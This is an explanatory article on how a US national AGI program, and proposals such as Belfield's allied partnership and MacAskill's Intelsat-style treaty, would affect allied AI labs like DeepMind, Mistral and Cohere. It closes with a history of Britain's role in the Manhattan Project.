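# What would happen to frontier AI labs in allied countries under a US national AGI program

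## What is a US national AGI program, and which allied labs would it affect?

A US national AGI program would be a government-directed effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. The leading American AI companies would work together on it as one project, whoever formally owned them. No such program exists, but since 2024 US politicians, advisers and company heads have argued about whether to start one or settle for weaker forms of state control. They argue mostly about American companies and China, but the outcome would also affect AI developers in allied countries, including Google DeepMind in London, Mistral in Paris, Cohere in Toronto and several firms in Japan.

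A frontier lab is an organisation that trains AI models with capabilities at or near the best that exist at the time. That standard keeps rising, so a lab must keep improving its models to remain at the frontier. Training requires computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centers. It produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough compute can run the model, so governments care where the weights are stored and who can copy them. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight.

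Governments can control labs without taking them over, through contracts, minority equity stakes, export rules and reviews of models before release. This is usually called soft nationalization. Governments can use these tools extensively while the labs stay separate and keep competing with each other. Soft nationalization becomes a national program once officials decide which lab trains which model, and on whose chips. The labs are then working as one project, even if their shares still trade separately.

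### The 2024 recommendation

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) formally proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI as the first of its ten key recommendations. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on how trade with China affects security, and all 12 members voted for the report. A few months earlier, the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner had forecast a government AGI project in a widely read essay.

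The commission proposed two specific measures under that phrase. Congress would authorize the executive branch to sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and would fund those contracts. The secretary of defense would also give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the highest priority rating for national defense orders. Suppliers must fill DX orders before all others, so an American project's DX-rated chip order would go ahead of an order from, say, a French lab.

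Neither measure merges any companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would remain separate firms with a very large government customer, and the two measures would deliver much less than the comparison with the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, implies. The goal is also vague. The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains, then added that they would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. A program could meet the first standard years before the second.

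The recommendation went against the mood in Washington. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners that February, reported that both parties wanted to outcompete China but that neither the Trump administration nor Congress intended to regulate AI much. Some people who wanted a big program disliked the Manhattan Project model. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argued for something closer to the Apollo program, which was public and civilian-led. Martell was himself a defense insider, having been the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. The two expected secret, military development to destroy public trust and start a race to build huge projects, which China excels at. They also thought that an attempt to restrict AGI knowledge would probably fail because the underlying techniques had already spread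 around the world.

Chessen and Martell estimate that both historical programs cost about 0.4 percent of US economic output a year, or roughly $100 billion today. Buying the labs at market price would cost far more, which is why nobody serious proposes it. In September 2026, OpenAI alone was reportedly raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, equal to fourteen years of spending at that rate.

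### Stakes, reviews and the word "nationalization"

Washington's actions over the following two years were more piecemeal. In December 2025 the White House brought in 24 technology companies, including Nvidia, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, to coordinate on the "Genesis Mission". *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives* (Long, 2025) described the mission as an executive order directing the Department of Energy and the science agencies to adopt AI. That is far short of an order to build AGI, although the name sounds like an AGI program.

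In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their most advanced models before public release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic already had similar arrangements. On June 2 President Trump signed an order asking companies to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release. Participation was voluntary, and the order rejected any licensing scheme.

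An argument about government ownership of AI firms began the same week. Senator Bernie Sanders announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, attacked the bill on June 5 as nationalization that would speed up a fusion of companies and government. Hours later, Trump told reporters that the government might take direct stakes in companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Lichtenberg also cites a Cato Institute estimate that the administration already held stakes in roughly 20 private companies.

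Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been privately pitching a much smaller version. Under his plan, every leading US lab would give 5% of its equity to a public fund modeled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* valued OpenAI's 5% at about $42.6 billion, based on its $852 billion valuation that spring. The talks were at an early stage, a deal might have needed an act of Congress, and Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign of joining.

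Both plans are called public ownership, but they would affect the industry's structure very differently. A 5% holder would collect dividends, while the Sanders fund would hold half the voting shares of each big AI company and take seats on their boards, so it could block major decisions at all of them. The fund is the closest thing in the 2026 debate to a common owner, which could in principle order its companies to pool their work. However, Sanders presented the bill as a way to share AI's wealth, and a fund can pay dividends without merging anything.

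When TIME asked Trump on September 28 whether he would nationalize the frontier labs, he said no. He said "I might" when asked about taking shares in them, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in the company.

Commentators disagree about what to call these measures. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argued that nationalization normally starts with equity stakes, procurement, export controls and national-security vetoes, and concluded that it had already begun. The Cairo Review's June 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argued that the United States was not close to formal nationalization, but that soft nationalization was under way. The second description is more useful for understanding the allies' problem,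 because Washington owning 5% of each of five competing labs would be very different from it running a single lab.

The Cairo Review also set out how the state's hold might tighten. Officials would start by gaining sight of what the labs do, through mandatory reporting, model tests and disclosure of large computing clusters. They would move on to conditional permission, with a say over certain deployments and over any release of weights. After that would come operational integration, in which the labs run classified development work and the government directs how they use their capacity. Outright seizure would be a live option only if all of this failed, or after a crisis. The essay named four things that could speed up the process:

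- a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, for instance in hacking or biology
- a major training run that officials learn about too late
- military dependence on frontier models
- a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough

A national AGI program, meaning labs working as one project, would begin somewhere in the operational integration stage. By the summer of 2026 the US government had reached the conditional permission stage in an improvised way, through two steps that left the labs under separate direction. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and in June a US export order took two Anthropic models offline worldwide for most of the month.

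### The White House Accord

The most formal agreement between the government and the labs so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI in general.) OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the one-page accord, which Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as telling the companies to press ahead and police themselves, with a vague reference to future laws or regulations.

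*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) lists the accord's four commitments. Each company should have internal controls that track what its models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, and that can stop the models from launching cyberattacks. A dedicated team should run those controls, an outside auditor should check them, and an independent committee of the board should oversee both. Several signatories already did some of this.

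The administration has followed up through its AI task force, which adopted a charter in mid-October, Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On December 3, task force members met the signatories and set deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are to form their safety teams and hire auditors by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027.

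As of December 5, 2026, nobody has ordered a merger of American AI labs. Congress has not funded a Manhattan Project-style program, the president has ruled out nationalization, and the Accord assumes separate companies, each with its own board and auditor. People are planning for a merger and arguing about it, and a crisis could quickly make one more likely.

All six signatories are American companies. The arrangement presumably covers the models that Google's researchers build in London. Mistral, Cohere and the Japanese developers are not part of it.

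### The allied labs

| Lab | Country | Owner | Rough standing, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | UK (London headquarters, with large US teams) | Alphabet, Google's US parent | At the frontier |
| Mistral | France | Founders and outside investors | Below the frontier; known for open-weight models |
| Cohere | Canada | Founders and outside investors | Below the frontier; sells mainly to businesses and governments |
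| Sakana AI | Japan | Founders and outside investors | Below the frontier; a small research company |
| Preferred Networks | Japan | Founders and outside investors | Below the frontier; builds Japanese-language models |
| NTT and SoftBank | Japan | Stock-market shareholders | Below the frontier; in-house Japanese-language models |

The only frontier lab in the table belongs to an American company, and the independently owned labs all train weaker models. Both facts affect what a US program could do to these labs.

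### Three fates, and a fourth that they hide

Absorption means that an allied lab's people, models or computing power become part of the US program. This could happen with or without a treaty. Alphabet could in principle assign its London researchers to the program much as it assigns them to products. A program with enough money could also hire Mistral's or Cohere's best engineers individually. Absorption can be partial if the model weights move to a secure American site and the staff stay where they are.

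Exclusion means that the program keeps a lab out and the lab loses access to the program's models, and perhaps to American chips. As a middle position, the US government might let an allied company or ministry rent the program's models. The customer would have the capability, but the US government could change the terms at short notice.

The remaining possibility is that a lab survives as a pole, meaning an actor that can build and deploy frontier AI without another actor's permission. This requires both capability and independence, and no lab in the table clearly has both today. DeepMind trains frontier models, but its parent company in California has final authority over it. Mistral, Cohere and the Japanese developers make their own decisions but do not train frontier models, so they would have to become poles before they could survive as poles.

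An allied lab excluded from the US program would fall far behind the frontier rather than become a rival center. On the day of the merger it might still look independent, because it would have its staff, its weights and the chips it had already installed, and no American official would sit in its meetings. But the US program would train its next models on pooled compute, while the excluded lab would have to work with its existing chips and without the American models that its engineers had used to write code and run experiments. Its existing model would work as well as before, and many hospitals and ministries might go on using it, even though much better models would exist.

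An excluded lab could therefore count as a separate power center on the day of the merger but no longer count as one a year or two later. It would remain one only if it, or the governments behind it, could replace the chips, money and researchers that the American program had cut off or hired away.

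## What do proposals for a national program say about allies?

Most proposals for a national AGI program focus on beating China and give allied countries only a few sentences, and allied labs even less. A few authors want close allies to join a US-led project, and one has drafted voting rules for them. The rest describe a purely American program, and either have allies supplying parts or receiving benefits, or don't mention them. Joining the project would not keep an allied lab independent, because the coalition plans would end or cap frontier training outside it.

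### Coalitions led from Washington

In "IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner forecast a government AGI project that would include a coalition of democracies. He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He would bring in "the UK (Deepmind)", Japan and South Korea for the chip supply chain, and NATO members and other democracies for their industry. The computing clusters, worth trillions of dollars, would be built in the United States.

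Aschenbrenner's model for the inner alliance is the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on nuclear weapons. They also promised not to use the weapons against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. A similar consent clause for AGI would give a British prime minister a veto over how the United States used its most powerful military technology. That is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's main argument for a government project, which is that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) needs a single clear chain of command. He does not explain how an allied veto would fit into that chain of command, who would hold the model weights, or how the allies would vote, and he admits that hardly anyone has worked out how to organize such a project.

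Other countries would get a looser deal, modeled on the treaties that spread civilian nuclear power while limiting nuclear weapons. The coalition would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them and promise not to use it offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on uses of AI with military potential.

None of this had happened by May 2026. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog review of his forecasts, found that most of the technology predictions it examined had come true or were on course, but that the labs had not merged and democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition. Some of his deadlines run to 2028, so it is too early to call the political forecast wrong.

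In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2024) filled in many of the details that Aschenbrenner left out. He proposed a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" to train frontier models. Its members would include the UK, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and European countries such as France and the Netherlands. He borrowed the structure from the F-35 fighter jet program, which the United States leads with Lockheed Martin as the main contractor. Each partner country in that program belongs to one of three tiers, which reflect how much it pays, how much technology it receives and how early it gets the aircraft.

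Belfield considered giving allies formal votes, with decisions made by consensus, by simple majority or by votes weighted by contribution, as at the International Monetary Fund. He expected the US government to dislike all three because it could face gridlock or lose a vote. In his plan, the US government would therefore make the decisions and notify or consult its partners. Allies could bargain over terms before joining, raise objections later and leave. The computing clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them.

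Allies could use the finished model in two ways. The project could offer an API, which lets customers use a model online without holding its weights. Or it could send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each member country, which would adapt the model and sell access to it locally. Inspectors would check that the licensee did not copy the weights or retrain the model for dangerous purposes. Belfield compares this to an enrichment plant shipping low-enriched uranium to power stations. Mistral or Cohere might profit from a license, but would then be distributing a model it had not built.

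The partnership would begin with one pilot training run and grow if that succeeded. It would then start to bring in the remaining private and national developers by controlling who got new chips. Manufacturers would sell the most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership. Licensed companies could get them once the partnership had moved on to the next generation. Even without a government ban, a lab in Paris or Toronto could not buy the hardware in time to train a frontier model, so it would have to join or settle for smaller models.

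Belfield ranks the allied project against a US-only project and continued private development on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, but last on feasibility, which is a serious weakness in a proposal that needs a dozen governments to agree. The US-only project comes first on security. The rankings are Belfield's judgments, and he presents them as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

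### Giving allies a vote

The philosopher William MacAskill has gone further and drafted a treaty in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. His is the only one of these plans that specifies voting shares, though he calls it work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

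MacAskill took his model from Intelsat, the international consortium that set up the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* traces the consortium to the early 1960s, when the US government wanted a global satellite system under American leadership. The government hoped to score a victory in the space race and to stop the telephone company AT&T from gaining a monopoly. A 1962 law created a new corporation, COMSAT, to develop the system with foreign partners. Intelsat was a commercial venture with strategic value, so it may be a closer parallel to AGI than a bomb project or a physics laboratory. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the lesson is that allies should have real influence over a few decisions, while the United States runs the project from day to day.

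The proposed treaty would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share sensitive intelligence as the "Five Eyes". MacAskill adds the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea because of their place in the chip supply chain. He leaves out Taiwan in the hope that China might join later. France is also not a founder, but the EU could buy in as an ordinary member.

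Shares in the project would be divided as follows:

- 52% for the United States
- 15% for the other eight founders combined
- 10% for all countries "in good standing", half of it split equally and half by population
- 23% for sale to later members, including companies, which would receive profits but no votes

A simple majority decides most questions, and the United States would hold one by itself. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These include which lab gets the development contract, what values the AI must follow, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights.

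The rule that six of the nine founders must agree to a major decision would protect allies much better than the rule that requires two-thirds of the votes by share. Under the first rule, Washington needs the support of five allies, and any four founders can block a decision. Under the second, all nine founders together own 67% of the project, just over two-thirds, but company shares carry no votes. If companies bought their whole 23% and the count left those shares out, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5%, and could meet the two-thirds requirement by itself.

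The treaty also has physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over the project once AGI exists. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centers. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founding country a part, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of those countries.

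These safeguards would let allies stop a model but not run one. They also wouldn't fully protect the weights, because a data center normally has to decrypt them in memory to use the model, and whoever controls the building could try to copy them then. So in addition to split keys, the treaty would need chips that keep the weights secret even from the data center's operator.

The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and MacAskill names Google DeepMind as a candidate alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. Outside the project, any member training a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> basic computing operations would need the project's approval and would have to accept oversight to confirm that the model could not do much AI research by itself. The project could change this limit, which is about 50 times the compute that Belfield gives for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

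Countries that stayed out but respected the limit would get cheap, restricted API access, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Only members would get the right to buy frontier chips. A country that defied the limit would lose all AI-related trade with the members. If France stayed out, it could keep Mistral running below the limit, but backing an attempt by Mistral to catch up with the frontier would risk that penalty.

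### The US-only designs

The US-China commission's 2024 recommendation gives allies no role. It would strengthen an American program through contracts and priority ratings, but it does not call for other governments to join and would not prohibit allied labs from doing anything.

*Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a six-page memo that the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, addressed to the president in January 2025, recommends several parallel "moonshot" programs. One would build an AGI cluster on a military base near Washington, with a general in charge and the president's AI czar overseeing the work. The memo calls for international cooperation on security, including shared information, joint research and common standards, but does not mention allied labs. It also recommends strict export controls to keep AI source code, hardware designs and training data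 from adversaries, but does not explain how the controls would apply to friendly countries.

Allies have a larger but still secondary part in *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year and concluded that superintelligence must be "built by, secured in, and controlled from America". They want the United States to share the benefits with allies, partly to keep them aligned with American policy. They also suggest working with the Dutch, Japanese and German governments to protect chipmaking equipment from spies and saboteurs. Foreign researchers could join the project after vetting, through an expanded version of the scheme that US national laboratories use to hire people from abroad.

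That last idea could affect allied labs more than a treaty would, because the project could recruit their researchers without giving their governments any say in how it used the work.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) assumes a single project under direct US control. Her main check on it is a board of technical experts that Congress would empower to approve or refuse new training runs. She notes that the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial priorities, might let the president direct so much computing power to the project that nobody outside it could train a frontier model. Lawyers disagree about whether the act allows this.

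Proposals for a US-only program mostly leave open what happens to labs that the program does not control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) addresses the question directly. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI. Barnett and Scher expect a successful US project to stop unauthorized development, for instance by "absorbing friendly AI projects and blocking adversaries". They list how it would absorb them as an open research question and mark it as especially important. They point to the Defense Production Act as a way to absorb American companies, but for foreign countries they list only incentives, such as access to AI or the threat of sanctions. Barnett and Scher predict absorption but do not recommend it, because they consider the whole strategy unacceptably dangerous.

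| Plan | Allied participants | Who decides | Compute and weights | Terms for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | UK, Japan, South Korea, other democracies | Unspecified, apart from a possible consent rule | Clusters in the US; weights unspecified | Peaceful benefits if they give up rival projects |
| Belfield | UK, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, some EU countries | US government, after consulting allies | Clusters in the US; licensed copies of weights possible abroad | Left for further research |
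| Forethought | Eight founders besides the US; others may buy in | US on most matters; six of nine founders on major ones | Half of compute in the US; weights split among founders | API access and profits if they respect the training limit |
| US-China commission | None | US government | Unspecified | None |
| Special Competitive Studies Project | None | AI czar and a general | Main cluster on a US military base | Cooperation on security |
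| Harris and Harris | Vetted foreign researchers; some governments help to protect chip tools | United States | New secure sites in the US | Shared benefits for allies |

The plans at the top of the table are the best for allied governments, but they may not be the best for those countries' labs. Belfield's partnership would cut independent labs off from new chips, and MacAskill's treaty would cap what they could train. Under the commission's plan, Mistral would get nothing from Washington but could legally train whatever it could afford. France might have to give up on Mistral building frontier models in exchange for a strong role in the joint project.

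### Chips, secrets and the chain of command

Supporters of including allies usually start with the role allies play in making chips. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures most of those chips in Taiwan, and firms in Japan and South Korea supply other essential parts. Belfield argues that allies could withhold these resources from a US-only project and use them in their own, which would at least slow the US relative to China.

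Supplying chips and chipmaking equipment gives allies strong leverage if AGI takes many years to build, but little if it arrives soon. Harris and Harris estimated in April 2025 that if superintelligence came within about two years, the United States probably already had enough chips to train it. They thought an attack on ASML would matter most if the project ran beyond 2027 or 2028, because new machines take years to affect chip production. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea have the most leverage, which does little for labs in Britain, France or Canada. The United States can also buy chips from a country without admitting that country's AI developers to the program.

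Money is a weaker reason to include allies. Forethought projects that the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the eight allied founders paid in proportion to their 15% stake, they would contribute $150 billion. That would help, but Harris and Harris reported that the big American cloud companies expected to spend twice as much on infrastructure in 2025 alone.

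A better reason to include allies is that they could check the project's power. A government that controlled superintelligence alone might use it to dominate other countries or its own citizens. Harris and Harris themselves warn that a handful of people could end up in command, but they would rely on American safeguards, such as requiring several leaders to approve major decisions. MacAskill would add foreign governments as a further check, because each would fear losing its own power and insist on limits. Belfield also expects a joint project to reassure rivals, since a president would struggle to plan a surprise attack while keeping allies informed.

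However, consultation alone is a weak check on the US government. Under Belfield's plan, an ally that objected could leave, but the clusters and the best copy of the model would still be in America. Its threat to leave would matter most early on, while the project still needed its chips or money, and much less after the model was finished. MacAskill's votes and kill switches would constrain the US government more, so it is less likely to accept them.

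Secrecy is the most obvious argument for keeping allies out. Lab researchers told Harris and Harris that some insights could make training ten times more efficient and that one expert could explain them to another in ten minutes. Every additional government means more people who might hear them. Belfield notes that Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most damaging Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen. He adds that several other atomic spies were American, and that the Five Eyes countries have protected shared intelligence for decades.

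For now, the secrecy argument is also weaker than it looks. Harris and Harris advise assuming that China already knows all the American labs' algorithmic secrets. A senior researcher at one leading lab told them that well over half of the lab's frontier researchers were born abroad. Excluding the British government would do little for security while American companies leak this badly. Exclusion would make more difference once the United States had secured its own labs, because partners would then account for more of the remaining risk.

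The need for speed and clear command gives Washington a stronger reason to run the program alone. Aschenbrenner imagines officials having to decide whether to delay a training run by three months because of ambiguous safety tests, just as they learn that China has stolen the model. Six governments could not easily agree on that in a week. MacAskill's treaty would leave most such decisions to the United States but require allied approval to deploy a model. Belfield models his proposal on the F-35 program, which he acknowledges became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

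Supporters of a coalition can reply that slowness is sometimes useful. By pooling chips and talent and stopping rival projects among its members, a coalition could build a longer lead over China, then use some of that time to work on safety. This works only if the extra lead is longer than the time lost in negotiation, and nobody has measured either. The argument is more convincing if AGI is many years away.

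Washington has good reasons to cooperate with the governments that control chip supplies, but much weaker ones to give them a veto. It has little reason to bring in allied labs as institutions, apart from Google DeepMind, which it can already reach through Alphabet. Timing also favors a US-only start. Harris and Harris expect American leaders to recognize the need for a project suddenly, and in a crisis a president could sign contracts with American companies long before nine governments could ratify a treaty. MacAskill advises the allies to form their own bloc and agree on terms, so that they have an offer ready when Washington begins to act.

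## How did the Manhattan Project treat its allied partners?

The Manhattan Project absorbed Britain's atomic bomb program in 1943 under the Quebec Agreement. In 1946, Congress barred American officials from sharing the results with Britain or any other country. The British built their own bomb, tested it in 1952 and regained American cooperation in 1958. Advocates of an allied AGI project tend to cite the 1943 agreement, as Aschenbrenner does when he uses it as his model, but an ally deciding whether to join would learn more from what happened afterward.

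### Britain's early lead

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235, not the tons others had assumed. The British government formed a committee, code-named MAUD, to investigate. By the summer of 1941 the committee saw a reasonable chance of building a bomb before the war ended (Attlee and Churchill, 1945, *Statement by Prime Minister Attlee and Former Prime Minister Churchill*). Churchill's government then set up a directorate to run the work, under the deliberately dull name Tube Alloys.

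The Americans were behind at this point. Vannevar Bush, who ran US war research, received the MAUD report in October 1941 and used its findings to win President Roosevelt's backing for a much larger effort. On October 11 Roosevelt wrote to Churchill suggesting that the two countries coordinate the work or even run it jointly. Churchill didn't reply until December, and the programs stayed separate. The British worried about security on the American side, although a Soviet agent in London, John Cairncross, had already given Moscow the MAUD report.

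That hesitation badly weakened Britain's position. The US spent heavily on its own project after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and by July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of Tube Alloys, was warning Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset". Britain had been the stronger partner nine months earlier, but now it needed a merger.

By then Bush and his colleague James Conant, the president of Harvard, thought they could manage without British help. In October 1942 they persuaded Roosevelt to build the bomb independently, and in December he agreed to share only what Britain could use during the war. The Americans stopped passing on information about plutonium, heavy water production and bomb design. Britain stopped sending scientists in retaliation, and the Americans then cut off everything else.

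The United States was reluctant to share its work partly for commercial reasons. Bush and Conant suspected that the British wanted to join for the sake of scientific and commercial prestige after the war, according to Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Conant on the role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (2012). Their suspicion grew because the director of Tube Alloys, the British bomb project, was on loan from the chemical company ICI. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, thought the United States was doing 90% of the work and saw little reason to share.

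British officials considered building a bomb alone. They estimated that a plant to separate uranium-235 would cost up to £53 million, and that the whole project would need 20,000 workers and 500,000 tons of steel. It would probably come too late for the war in Europe. Churchill took studies of an independent project to Washington in May 1943 to put pressure on Roosevelt, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). The threat was weak, and his personal appeal to Roosevelt seems to have mattered more. The Americans had also decided they wanted a few British scientists after all, especially James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron.

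### The Quebec Agreement

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the agreement in secret on August 19, 1943. The text, in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), has five main provisions:

- Neither country would use the bomb against the other.
- Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
- Neither would give third parties any information about it without mutual consent.
- The US president would decide what industrial or commercial benefits Britain could have after the war.
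- A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the joint work.

The fourth provision gave the White House power over any future British nuclear industry. Churchill accepted it because he cared more about getting the technical information Britain needed to build its own bomb after the war.

Even that information came with limits. Scientists from the two countries could share freely if they were working on the same part of the project, but the committee had to approve arrangements for sharing the design and operation of large plants case by case. All the large plants were in the United States, so this rule let the Americans control how much Britain learned about producing uranium-235 and plutonium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, used the rules' vague wording to keep the British out of much of the work.

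The British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate* uses a 1953 minute by Churchill's scientific adviser to reconstruct how the consent clause was applied in 1945. In April the Americans told London that they proposed to bomb Japan in August. Churchill initialed his approval on July 1 without taking the matter to his Cabinet, and a British representative gave formal consent in Washington on July 4. Britain was agreeing to a plan the Americans had already made, so the episode doesn't show what would have happened if Britain had refused.

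### Los Alamos and Montreal

Chadwick led the British mission and gave up hope that Britain could build its own bomb during the war. He tried to meet every request Groves made for people, and officials in London pulled scientists off other war work to send them. Some helped with uranium separation in New York and Berkeley. Others went to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, where four of them became group leaders. The mission's members included William Penney, who observed the bombing of Nagasaki, and Klaus Fuchs, who was a Soviet spy.

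British, Canadian and French scientists worked on reactors at the Montreal Laboratory. Some of the French had escaped in 1940 with a stock of heavy water, which slows neutrons inside a reactor. The laboratory relied on American data, so the cut-off of 1942–43 set it back badly. After the Quebec Agreement, Groves agreed to supply heavy water for a reactor at Chalk River, Ontario. He gave the laboratory data from American research reactors, but nothing from the plutonium plant at Hanford or about plutonium chemistry. On September 5, 1945, a small reactor at Chalk River called ZEEP became the first to run outside the United States.

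Canada had a seat on the Combined Policy Committee although it had not signed the agreement. On the day of the signing, Churchill sent the text to Prime Minister Mackenzie King and told him that Roosevelt had accepted a Canadian member, according to the Churchill Archives Centre (1943). France had no seat. In 1944 the Americans discovered that Britain had promised the French scientist Hans von Halban that it would share nuclear information with France after the war in return for the use of French reactor patents. They objected that this violated the third-party clause, and Britain broke its promise. Anderson suggested offering France a place in the project later, but Churchill refused.

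Joining the American project cost Britain some of its freedom to deal with other allies, even after the war. Attlee, Churchill's successor, told Commonwealth ministers that Britain had to act in agreement with Washington and Ottawa when using information that came partly from them, according to the *Minutes of Meeting of Prime Ministers* published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT).

### How Congress ended the partnership

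In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill initialed a memorandum at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. It promised full collaboration on atomic energy, for military and commercial purposes, after the defeat of Japan, unless both countries agreed to end it. Hardly anyone in Washington knew about the memorandum, and Bush found out only afterwards, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Roosevelt died the following April, and his officials could not find the American copy, so Churchill sent them a photostat in July 1945 (*Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*). The original turned up many years later in the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, apparently because someone had thought the code name "Tube Alloys" referred to naval guns or boiler tubes.

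After the war, the Americans told the British that they would stop sharing information until the governments made new arrangements. Attlee, Truman and King signed a memorandum in Washington in November 1945 calling for "full and effective cooperation". Britain wanted to build large reactors to make plutonium, and Attlee took the phrase to cover American plant designs. Truman replied on April 20, 1946 that nobody had told him the memorandum would oblige the United States to help build a plant, and that he would not have signed it if they had (quoted in *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an extract from his memoirs). Attlee answered in June that Britain had put its wartime effort into radar and jet engines because it trusted it would get the results of the American work.

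The Americans gave other reasons too. One was the worry that plutonium reactors in Britain would be exposed in another war, according to Arneson's State Department summary, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Another was that the United Nations was discussing international control of atomic energy, and a new agreement might have had to go on its public register. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* (1946) reports that Attlee urged King to take a strong line, but Canada's member of the Combined Policy Committee had sided with the Americans over the UN problem. The junior partners never formed the kind of bloc that MacAskill recommends to allies today.

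Congress was meanwhile debating an atomic energy bill. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and Groves told senators that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist from the Montreal Laboratory, had passed information to Soviet agents. Congress toughened the bill, and Truman signed it on August 1.

Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) gives the full text of this law, usually known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. The act created a category of "restricted data" covering atomic weapons, the production of material for them and the use of that material for power. Anyone who gave such data to a foreign country to help it faced up to 20 years in prison, and could face death if they meant to injure the United States. The act made no exception for wartime partners, and British scientists still in the country lost access to papers they had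 written days before.

Roosevelt's promises could not prevent this because they were executive agreements, which a president makes without the Senate's approval and which a later act of Congress overrides in American law. The McMahon Act recognized only treaties approved by the Senate and agreements "hereafter approved by the Congress", so a secret deal from 1943 would not have counted even if someone had produced it. Churchill told Parliament in 1954 that ratification had never come up in either country because the matter was so secret (Hansard, 1954). In June 1947 Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin complained that the United States had not kept to the agreements it made at Quebec and Hyde Park. The American ambassador replied that the law now prohibited a full exchange (Douglas, 1947, *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State*).

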